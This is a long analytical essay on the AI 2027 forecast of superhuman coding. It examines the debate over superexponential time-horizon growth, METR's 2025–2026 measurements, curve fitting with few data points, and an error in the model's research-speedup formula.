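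The AI Futures Project offers a fallback argument in case a superintelligence's time horizon is finite but huge. Forecasters could first estimate the effective compute needed for superintelligence by another method, such as a comparison with the human brain or an extrapolation of revenue. They could then guess the superintelligence's time horizon, perhaps a million or a billion years. If no exponential that roughly fits the past reaches that horizon with that much effective compute, growth must be faster than exponential.

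Going from 15 minutes to a million years takes about 33 doublings, which is roughly 12 years at 4.5 months per doubling or 19 years at METR's long-run rate of seven months. The fallback therefore works only if superintelligence arrives sooner than that. A forecaster who uses it has already assumed short timelines, so the resulting curve is not independent evidence for them.

### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

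Lifland's other main argument applies more directly to the range that matters. He divides coding skills into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency. Long projects have a repeating structure in which someone breaks the task into parts, attempts one, and moves on if it works, or otherwise tries again or changes the plan. Doing this well depends on planning, a sense of which directions are promising, and the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

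The AI Futures Project argues that getting better at short tasks mostly means acquiring many separate pieces of knowledge, while getting better at very long tasks mostly means improving long-horizon agency skills, which are used repeatedly within a project. These skills are similar across long tasks, so improving them helps with many tasks at once. On this view, an AI should need a smaller increase in effective compute to go from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 than from one minute to two.

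The original version of this argument compared month-long with day-long tasks for people. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether it would apply to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Elsewhere, AI 2027 similarly estimated that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long tasks.

titotal checked what these statements implied. There are roughly six doublings in each of the two longer gaps, and 0.9^6 is about 0.53, so "twice as easy" agrees with the 10% rule. He also calculated that the rule makes the step from one month to two "60% easier" than the step from one day to two. This seems to be a slip. About five doublings separate a day from a month, and 0.9^5 is 0.59, so the later step would be about 60% as hard, or 40% easier.

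He doubted that the claims were true even for people. He argued that an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. He was even more sceptical about language models, because they learn from huge numbers of examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. He wanted the authors to find an actual measure of difficulty and show that each doubling was 10% easier by that measure.

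The scarcity of long training examples would be a serious obstacle if AIs could learn to do year-long projects only from records of year-long projects. It matters much less if planning and error correction learned on tasks of a few hours also work on tasks of a few months. Lifland's argument relies on the assumption that they do, and titotal's on the assumption that they mostly do not. Neither side cites an experiment that could help settle this, such as training an AI only on tasks below a certain length and measuring its success on longer ones.

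One AI safety researcher who responded to the AI Futures Project's reply raised the more basic objection that, in their experience, AIs had become very good at in-the-moment reasoning without overcoming their fundamental limitations in long-term agency. The researcher thought it more than 50% likely that superintelligence would need at least one more breakthrough. If so, time horizons might stop doubling at some point until that breakthrough came, and no smooth curve would describe their growth.

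The strongest claim that faster-than-exponential growth has already begun comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It argues that progress at 50% reliability is well into the superexponential range for software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI that keeps noticing and recovering from its mistakes can continue for as long as the task requires, so beyond some point each doubling is easier than the one before.

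Suppose an AI makes mistakes at a steady rate, fails to catch a fraction u of them, and fails the task if it misses even one. Its time horizon is then proportional to 1/u. Halving u doubles the horizon, but the horizon becomes infinite only if u falls to zero. Error recovery can therefore explain very long horizons without faster-than-exponential growth. It produces such growth only if each halving of u is easier than the last. That is believable when an automatic test catches almost everything, as in Redwood Research's examples. But Redwood Research thinks that on many other kinds of task, AIs are held back by poor judgement and have trouble recognising their own mistakes. A superhuman coder would have to handle both kinds of task, which is partly why Lifland set his threshold so high.

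### The delay between training and release

Lifland withdrew an argument about the time companies take to release a model after training it. According to rumour, OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, while xAI released Grok 3 after only a month. Since METR plots horizons by release date, the argument was that allowing for the shrinking delay would tilt the trend further towards superexponential growth.

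A shrinking delay between training and release makes progress look faster than it was, as titotal showed. Suppose two models come out 24 months apart and the horizon doubles six times between them. The release dates give a doubling time of four months. If the older model waited seven months for release and the newer one waited only one, the company finished training them 30 months apart, and the true doubling time is five months.

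The effect on the curve's shape depends on when the delay shrank. If it shrank at a constant rate, correcting for it changes the slope of the line, but an exponential trend stays exponential. If it shrank mainly in the last year or two, the correction flattens the most recent part of the trend, where growth had seemed to speed up. titotal illustrated this with invented delays, since the real ones are mostly unknown, but doubted that the comparison was sound, because METR had tested GPT-4 as released and the model had probably improved during the seven months.

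Lifland agreed to remove one argument for superexponential growth. The project's later reply concedes that the argument was flawed and points out that it had appeared only in a footnote.

### The shape that the arguments support

The two remaining arguments don't lead to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The argument from an infinite horizon requires an asymptote but doesn't determine the path to it. Lifland's own expectation that METR's success curve will flatten can produce a very different path.

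Suppose that the success rate on one-second tasks stays fixed above 80% while the slope β falls linearly to zero over 45 months. The logarithm of the horizon in seconds is then proportional to 1/β, so it doubles when β halves. A horizon of 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, becomes 900² seconds, or 225 hours, after 22.5 months. The model's curve also starts at 15 minutes, grows at almost the same pace at first, and reaches infinity in the same month, but after 22.5 months it has only reached 24 hours.

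The argument from long-horizon skills implies that doublings should start to shrink noticeably only once those skills dominate. Lifland guesses from his own coding experience that this happens at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. A four-month project seems to him to involve much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and this difference seems larger than the one between a four-hour and a one-hour project. On its own, this could just as well mean that the step from one month to four is harder. It favours shorter doublings only if those skills carry over as he believes.

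His May 2025 revision had already moved in this direction, with most runs switching to superexponential growth only partway through. A delayed switch fits the argument better than growth that is superexponential from the start. titotal accepted that the revision met some of his objections but thought most still stood. He had counted about nine parameters in the simpler method before the revision added more. The added flexibility has a drawback, because a wide enough range of switching points can fit almost any opinion about when the trend will bend. If the switch comes late, little of the growth is superexponential. With a switch at a horizon of one month, the AI has already completed more than nine ordinary doublings and is just short of Jurkovic's threshold.

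For the successor model, Lifland tried to base the curve on his judgement of difficulty without letting the resulting date influence him. He estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be relative to each other, and only afterwards worked out what his answers implied for d, which is 1 minus the shrink fraction. The AI Futures Project reports two results:

| Comparison | Implied d |
|---|---|
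| 1 to 4 hours against 1 to 4 weeks | About 0.93 |
| 1 to 4 weeks against 1 to 4 years | About 0.7 |

In working time, the first result means Lifland judged the step from one to four weeks about two thirds as hard as the step from one to four hours. The second means he judged the step from one to four years about a seventh as hard as the step from one to four weeks. A single constant d cannot match both. By his own estimates, the model's curve bends too sharply at short horizons compared with long ones.

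He tried other functions but found none that matched his intuitions better and was comparably simple, so he kept the original form. He settled on a d of 0.92, close to the first of his two results. He rejected 0.7 because it fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive compared with extrapolations of other trends. At the original doubling time, a d of 0.7 from the start would put the singularity only 15 months away.

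The procedure improved on the original, in which Lifland set the value to 0.9 because, he told AXRP, it seemed roughly reasonable. Hiding the implied curve made it harder to steer the estimates towards a preferred date, but they still came from one person, and Lifland does not regard them as strong evidence. He also gives some weight to how well the parameter fits past data, although he told Filan that this felt a bit like cheating, because he believes the trend will eventually be superexponential almost regardless of the existing data.

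Meanwhile, his confidence in superexponential growth has risen. He said in the same interview that in April 2025 he had thought it was probably correct, but gave it 45%, the same as exponential growth, because he saw little empirical support and knew that many others disagreed. In December 2025 he called that too low, and by the interview he was at about 90%. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the later one covers a wide range of values for d, including some like 0.99 that barely differ from an exponential over the relevant range, while the original 45% all went to a single value, 0.9.

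## What the time horizon data can and cannot settle

Lifland became more confident in superexponential growth mainly because of conceptual arguments. METR's measurements could in principle have supported him too, because steadily shrinking doubling times should appear as a bend in the trend. When titotal looked for that bend in the data available at the time, he found that curves with very different forecasts fitted the data equally well.

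### Two fits to eleven points

titotal had only eleven data points, and he fitted two curves to them with three adjustable parameters each. The first has the same form as the AI 2027 superexponential, without the research speedup. Its best fit starts at 9.5 minutes, with a first doubling of 0.3855 years (about 4.6 months) and a shrink fraction of 8.38%. The second is a curve of his own that he calls "quadexp". With t in years from spring 2025, the form that reproduces his dates is

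H(t) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

A plain exponential has only the first term in the exponent. The squared term steadily raises the pace, from 2.17 doublings a year at the start to 2.37 after one year and 2.57 after two. Both curves are therefore superexponential, but quadexp never becomes infinite.

titotal called the difference in fit negligible, and the formulas agree. Going back from spring 2025 to the release of GPT-2 in early 2019, the two curves are never more than about 15% apart. The table continues them into the future, again in working time.

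| Years after spring 2025 | Refitted superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 years | 1.2 months |
| 4.6 | Infinite | 4 months |

After one year the curves differ by a factor of 1.4. METR's error bars often extend a factor of two in either direction, so a measurement in spring 2026 would not have been precise enough to distinguish them. After two years the curves differ by a factor of more than three, and by the end of 2029 one gives an infinite time horizon while the other gives a horizon of a few months.

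Neither of titotal's two curves is the one the forecasters used, and he thought both fitted the data better. Refitting the superexponential form delays its singularity by only about ten months, from January to November 2029. Most of the disagreement about the future comes from the choice of formula, and eleven data points are too few to show which formula is right.

### Six ways to continue the trend

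titotal then drew six curves to show how many stories someone could tell with the same data. He endorsed none of them and did not think them equally likely.

| Curve | Assumption behind it | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the 2024–25 pace is real, and the earliest points are too small to count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
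| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's median inputs, with the research speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| "New normal" | Something such as agent training began a faster exponential in 2024, and it will last | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth has been speeding up slowly since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend holds, and the recent rise may be noise or a single boost | 2031 | 2035 |
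| "Last gasp" | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and stops at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The 10-hour ceiling in the last row is arbitrary. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so nobody can locate the ceiling until growth has clearly begun to slow. The other five stories all assume that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is achievable soon and that METR's scale is a reasonable measure of progress, but titotal did not accept all of these assumptions.

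Measurements have since ruled out the first two curves. Both reached an 80% horizon of 240 working hours by the middle of 2026, but the best figure in May was about three hours. That is more than six doublings short, far beyond any plausible measurement error. The second curve's failure is evidence against combining Jurkovic's median inputs with the original research speedup. It is much weaker evidence against the superexponential shape, because the same curve without the speedup would not reach 240 hours until the second half of 2027. The other four curves were all still possible.

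The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique, that people can draw many different lines through the data, and said the passage would have fit on its own blog. It disagrees with titotal about what a forecaster should do next. He favours the simplest curve, or no forecast, while the project thinks conceptual arguments can justify a more specific one.

### METR's case for a plain exponential

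METR fits an exponential curve to its time horizon data and explains why in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. For its original paper, it also tried linear and hyperbolic fits to the time horizons of AIs released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, so the level of any ceiling remains undetermined.

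Rejecting METR's hyperbolic fit does not rule out the AI 2027 curve with a shrink fraction of 0.1 or 0.08, although both curves become infinite at a finite date. An ordinary hyperbola is an extreme case of the superexponential formula. It has a shrink fraction of 0.5, which makes the exponent −1 and means each doubling takes half as long as the last.

titotal agreed with METR's decision not to fit anything more elaborate. Eleven points cannot support a formula with six or nine parameters, he argued, when even three lead to such different results. This is a good rule for describing the data, but it does not make the simplest curve the most likely future. Technologies do sometimes speed up or stall, and a straight line cannot anticipate either.

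Later attempts with more data have faced the same difficulty. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as a combination of a base-model component and a reasoning component. Of the three growth shapes it compares, an S-shaped curve has by far the lowest error, and it forecasts that capabilities will level off in the near future. This curve also has a lower error than METR's exponential, though the paper acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous because its model has more parameters. The errors are measured on the same data used to fit the curves, which favours flexible curves. The forecast was made in February 2026, and METR's measurements rose considerably that spring.

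Around the same time, a LessWrong contributor fitted four shapes to METR's enlarged data set: a plain exponential, two curves that bend upwards and one that levels off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well. The levelling curve almost never reached a one-month horizon; the other three reached it, but on different dates. One of the METR paper's authors replied that the older data, going back to GPT-2, would probably count against some of the four shapes. The contributor added those points, and the result barely changed.

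### What METR measured in 2026

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR reran 14 AIs on the new suite and recalculated the doubling time of the 50% horizon. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, where METR gives them.

| Trend measured from | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
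|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new figure for the whole period still includes their old results. The close agreement in the first row is therefore less reassuring than it looks. But the new figure for the period since 2023 is very near the 4.5 months, or 137 days, that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen for their model. Critics who preferred the long-run trend have to explain why the trend has been considerably faster over three years of data.

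The estimated doubling time gets shorter when the data start in a later year. A superexponential trend would produce this pattern, but so would an exponential trend that became steeper once, around 2024. To distinguish between them, METR would need to see whether growth sped up again after 2024, and it has data on few AIs from that period.

Changing the tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

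In March METR (2026) published a note on how much its results depend on modelling choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its code, a penalty term that made every fitted success curve too shallow. The mistake had raised the strongest AIs' fitted success rates on long tasks, which inflated their 50% horizons. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

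The note then reports the effects of other reasonable changes. The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the most sensitive to them because the model was the strongest AI METR had measured.

| Version of the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
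| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The second row is surprising because a better record on easy tasks lowers the horizon. METR's curve gives a strong AI almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the AI fails one, the fit flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task. The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

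The last row is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. When measured task lengths are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of AIs that can do those tasks. METR tried to remove this effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to no noise. It warns against taking the resulting figures too literally.

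All these changes lower the 50% horizon, but none of them changes the conclusion that horizons are growing fast. Lowering the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7 removes about three quarters of a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the pace since 2024. The reduction matters more for the shape of the curve, since any evidence of a bend depends heavily on the last few points. The AI 2027 forecast also uses the 80% horizon, where many of the alternatives raise recent values instead, by up to 100%.

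According to the note, METR best predicted performance on unseen tasks when it gave every AI's success curve the same slope. The differences in slope between AIs seem to be mostly noise so far, so there is no sign of the flattening that Lifland expects as AIs improve.

A separate problem is that equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates how hard each task is for AIs and compares this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

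The easy stretch may account for some of the speedup in 2024, because the leading AIs crossed it between 2023 and early 2025. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025. The easy stretch cannot account for everything, because Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a doubling time of less than four months, entirely above that stretch.

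METR was also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, and people have been timed on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Jurkovic's threshold is eight times as long as the longest task, and Lifland's is more than 600 times as long, so no result on this suite could show directly that an AI had reached either threshold.

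### A test in spring 2026

By May 2026 the forecast was more than a year old, which is long enough for a simple comparison. The predicted values here are calculated from the central inputs and do not come from a published forecast. They start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and leave out any research speedup.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the best measured 80% horizon was 1 hour 30 minutes on 20 April and 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. The table gives the predictions for 8 May from two possible starting dates. The first is roughly when AI 2027 came out, and the second is when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AI with the 15-minute horizon.

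| Curve | Starting on 1 April 2025 | Starting on 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 58 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1 hour 55 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Superexponential, first doubling 4.5 months | 2 hours 27 minutes | 3 hours 9 minutes |

With the February start, the superexponential comes within three minutes of the measured value, but the match is mostly luck. On 20 April, the same curve was at 2 hours 11 minutes from the April start, and the 4.5-month exponential was at 1 hour 45 minutes, both higher than the measured 1 hour 30 minutes. Eighteen days later, after one new result, the measured value was above both curves.

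The two faster curves are too close together for this test to separate. From the April start they differ by a factor of 1.28, well within METR's error bars. Moving the start back five weeks raises the exponential almost to where the superexponential had been. The 8 May date is when METR posted the new result, and METR can post a result well after an AI's release.

The 2026 measurements used the new suite and corrected code, so they are also not fully comparable with the 15-minute starting point, which came from the original suite and uncorrected code. Since the correction generally raised 80% horizons, the 2026 method would probably have given Claude 3.7 Sonnet a somewhat higher figure, which would raise all the predictions.

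The choice of parameters can also matter more than the curve's shape. For 8 May, titotal's refitted superexponential gave a time horizon of 1 hour 23 minutes, because it started from 9.5 minutes. A plain exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time came closer to the result.

The AI Futures Project had already met the problem of the starting date with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. In a footnote to its reply, the project calculated a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about four months counting from the publication of the forecast. The seven-month figure supports the long-run trend, and the four-month figure supports the recent one. However, the project miscounted the time between 1 April and 7 August as 3.2 months instead of 4.2. Correcting this raises the four-month figure to 5.3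 months, so the starting date still makes a considerable difference.

The test provides some evidence against the slowest curve. The May measurement is about three times what a 207-day doubling time would give from either starting date. But the April measurement is less than twice what that curve would give, so the case depends a good deal on a single AI.

### A blip, a faster exponential or a superexponential

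The spring test is part of a longer argument about the trend in 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that growth might have sped up that year, and suggested that this was because companies had begun to train AIs more heavily to work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal. They added that this could be a one-time boost, and that growth would then slow once companies had made the easy gains.

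titotal thought the forecasters had given the recent pace too much weight. Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has also had stretches above and below its trend. Someone making a long forecast should estimate the long-run rate, in his view, and the model instead projected the current rate forward. Even a lasting change would only show that growth had moved to a faster exponential. It would be weak evidence for a curve on which every doubling gets shorter.

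The AI Futures Project agreed in December 2025 that the recent rise was not strong evidence for superexponential growth. It said the data should not count as strong evidence against such growth either, and that it relied more on the conceptual arguments. This seems right on both counts, but it means the original write-up listed supporting evidence that the project no longer considered very informative.

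It has since become harder to argue that the faster growth was a brief blip. In January 2026, one of the time horizon paper's main authors noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, which is a doubling roughly every three and a half months (METR 2026). The same author cautioned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found fast growth outside METR's own tasks, with doubling times of two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and another set of programming problems.

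The recent speedup in time horizons could last for several years and still be temporary. Part of it comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, and companies have been giving this training a growing share of their computing power. That share cannot rise indefinitely. Once it is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total spending, and horizons might return to a slower pace. Such a slowdown would fit METR's long-run line better than either of the faster curves, but nobody can tell from the current data whether it will happen.

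The best evidence that the pace has changed a second time comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's 5 November report concluded that Anthropic's AIs were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On the composite benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the acceleration was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

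In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says the data on publicly available AIs could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased AIs rule this out, because including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

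Even if the acceleration is real, it does not show that horizon doublings are getting easier in the way the superexponential curve requires. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration, with great uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which the AI 2027 model treats separately as the research speedup. If a composite index tracks the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Project expects, a faster rise means only that effective compute is growing faster, which does not help estimate the shrink fraction.

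Infobae reports that METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration relative to that period. The AI 2027 forecasters treated part of the same period as unusually fast because they compared its time horizons with those since 2019.

Another dispute is whether any of these trends describes ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI data on tasks its staff give to AI. He reports that the 80% horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would imply. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give AIs harder tasks as the AIs improve. But a superhuman coder would have to do this kind of work, so the data are more relevant to forecasting one than scores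 on automatically marked tasks are.

METR has begun to widen its measurements. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AIs remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

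Longer tasks should eventually help distinguish between the curves. titotal's two fits imply 80% horizons of about 15 hours and 4 hours by spring 2027, and horizons more than 20 times apart a year later. METR would still have to know how long the new tasks take people, and for tasks lasting weeks it will often have to rely on estimates.

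## The assumed speedup of AI research and the test against the past

The disputed curves describe how much the time horizon grows for a given amount of AI progress. The model also assumes, in every run, including those the forecasters call exponential, that progress itself gets faster because AI systems help with AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, he got research speeds for 2022 that contradicted the forecasters' estimates. The AI Futures Project eventually traced the contradiction to an error in its code.

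### The speedup rule

The model measures AI's contribution with a research speedup multiplier, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. This is the pace of algorithmic progress (better training methods and other software improvements) divided by the pace human researchers would manage alone. Lifland and Jurkovic start it at about 1.1, in line with Jurkovic's guess that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, it reaches 8.5 in Lifland's estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's.

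The simulation measures progress in months at the 2024 pace. Each run first calculates how many of these months separate today's AI from a superhuman coder, and the median in the original model is roughly 60. If x is the fraction of that distance already covered, the published code sets Lifland's multiplier to

m = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

This interpolation is geometric, so equal steps in x multiply m by equal factors. Halfway to the superhuman coder, m is √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

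AI help speeds up only half of the progress, because the forecasters assumed that algorithms and additional computing power contributed equally in 2024. The overall speed v is the average of m and a compute term fixed at 1:

v = (m + 1) / 2

With Lifland's values, v rises from 1.05 to 4.75. (The code slows the growth of computing power and of the research workforce towards the end of the decade, on the view that investment and hiring cannot keep up. The calculations here leave this out.)

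The simulation then moves forward one day at a time. On the first day v is 1.05, so AI advances by 1.05 days of progress at the 2024 pace. That is a tiny part of 60 months, but it raises m from 1.1 to 1.1013 and v from 1.05 to 1.0506. On the second day AI advances by 1.0506 days, which brings the total to 2.1006. (titotal's own example has 1.1 days of progress on the first day, because it leaves out the averaging with compute.)

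These small gains compound. After one year m is 1.8, after two years it is 3.7, and the run finishes after 31 months instead of 60. titotal called an exact solution "a giant pain", but as long as the compute term stays fixed, the result is short:

calendar months / months of progress = 2 × [1 − ln(9.5 / 2.1) / ln(8.5 / 1.1)] ≈ 0.52

Here 9.5 and 2.1 are the final and initial multipliers, each plus one. Lifland's central values therefore cut the waiting time almost in half, whatever the shape of the curve. Jurkovic's lower multiplier cuts it by about 40%.

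### The exponential case in calendar time

In an exponential run, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of progress, 4.5 months at the 2024 pace. Because progress speeds up, the doublings take less and less calendar time. With Lifland's central values, the first takes a little over four months and the last before his ten-year threshold takes about one month. The exponential case is therefore superexponential on a graph of horizon against date, as titotal pointed out.

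If the simulation continued past the superhuman coder under the same rule, the multiplier would reach infinity at a finite date (a finite-time singularity), because it grows exponentially with progress and also sets the speed of progress. In Lifland's exponential case, that date is about eight months after the superhuman coder arrives. The program stops before then, so the singularity never appears in the results.

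In a superexponential run, the two kinds of acceleration combine. By the time the horizon approaches ten years, doubling it again requires less than a month of progress, which takes about six days with AI speeding up research.

The AI Futures Project described the word "exponential" as a difficult communication issue. It had meant exponential in relation to effective compute, and it added the qualification "before taking into account AI R&D automation" to the write-up. Practically none of the model's runs continue METR's straight line, since they start with a shorter doubling time and then speed up, but a reader who sees a 45% chance of exponential growth could easily take it as a 45% chance that the line continues.

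### Running the multiplier backwards

Backcasting this rule only requires a negative time step. titotal argued that the test was fair because 2025 is not a special date, so someone who had started the simulation in 2022 should get the same relative speeds. The forecasters also believed that AI had already sped up research a little, and a correct rule should reproduce that speedup.

As the simulation goes back in time, m falls towards zero and v towards one half. With Jurkovic's central inputs, titotal found an overall speed of around 0.6 in 2022 for both the exponential and the superexponential curve. Taken literally, this means the AI tools of 2022 made research slower than it would have been without AI. It also implies a large speedup between 2022 and 2025, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate for AI help in that period was 3 to 30%.

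titotal put the implied speedup at 66%. His rounded figures don't quite give this, since 1.1/0.6 is 1.83, an increase of 83%. But 1.1 is the multiplier for algorithms alone, while 0.6 is an overall speed, and the overall speed at the start of the forecast is 1.05. Solving the equations for January 2022 gives 0.63 on the superexponential curve and 0.69 on the exponential one, so overall progress sped up by about 67% or 52%. His figure is about right for the superexponential curve.

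This comparison understates the contradiction, because Jurkovic's 3 to 30% refers only to algorithmic progress. Without the fixed compute term, the multiplier for early 2022 is 0.26 or 0.38, depending on the curve, which would mean that algorithmic progress became three to four times as fast in just over three years.

titotal thought that the forecasters had expected a starting value of 1.1 to make the model agree with their estimate automatically. It does not, because the rule also determines the multiplier at every earlier date. To get a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from the same formula, he calculated, they would have to lower the value for a superhuman coder to about 1.17, which is hardly any speedup. He concluded that the formula itself was wrong.

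### The coding error

In his first reply, in June 2025, Lifland said that he and Kokotajlo had not had time to study this part of the critique and that the speedup seemed reasonable intuitively. The project's full reply late that year accepted that the backcast was inconsistent with its members' views and gave the reason. Lifland had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus one, which is the speedup itself, and then add the one back:

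m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

The table compares this with the published formula. A negative fraction refers to the past, so −1 is as far behind the starting point as the superhuman coder is ahead of it.

| Fraction of the way to a superhuman coder | Published multiplier | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
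| 0.75 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both formulas give the same speedup at the present and at the superhuman coder, so checking only those two points would not have revealed the difference. The intended multiplier never falls below 1, however far back it is extended, and most of its growth comes late. With the intended formula, 60 months of progress take 39 calendar months instead of 31. This eight-month difference is close to the nine months by which the correction alone delayed Lifland's median.

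Lifland justifies the intended formula with an intuition that doubling a percentage speedup is about equally hard at every level. Going from 10% to 20% should take as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. With 60 months to the superhuman coder, the percentage doubles roughly every ten months of progress. The project offers no data for this pattern.

Outsiders could not have recognised the error from the original write-up. The only description there was that the rate of progress rises exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate, which fits the published code at least as well as the intended formula. The project admits that the text was too imprecise to prove what Lifland had meant. The project's best evidence of his intent is that the program stores each multiplier with one already subtracted, which would be an odd choice if he had wanted to interpolate the full value. This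 is persuasive, but titotal was right about the formula that produced the published forecast. The May 2025 revision had the error too, because it kept the same formula inside a more elaborate model of research.

The reply mentions a smaller mistake in the starting value. The 1.1 compares the pace of research in early 2025 with the pace without AI, but the original model applies it to the pace of 2024, when researchers were already using AI, and so counts some of AI's help twice. On the corrected curve, the multiplier was about 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024, so the increase since then was less than 10%.

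### Running the time horizon backwards

The error also affected how well the model reproduced METR's measurements. titotal combined the speedup rule with each growth curve and plotted the resulting curves against past time horizons. The median superexponential curve did not match the data at all, and the exponential one was closer but still didn't fit well. He assumed that most of the real data would fall within the model's 80% range, but he thought real data should not be an edge case for the model.

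The AI Futures Project repeated the exercise with Lifland's inputs. It used the median inputs and, separately, the most typical of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in the median month. The results were similar. It called the exponential backcast decent but not great and the superexponential one poor.

The superexponential curve did badly because its doublings already take longer further in the past, and the faulty rule lengthened them more by slowing past research. GPT-2 was released in February 2019, about 74 calendar months before the start of the forecast. In Jurkovic's superexponential case, the published rule counts only about 50 months of progress in that period, so the horizon does not fall far enough going back in time.

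GPT-2's measured 50% time horizon is two seconds, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 0.4 seconds at the usual ratio between the two. The formulas should match that target. They give the following 80% horizons for GPT-2's release date, again with Jurkovic's central inputs.

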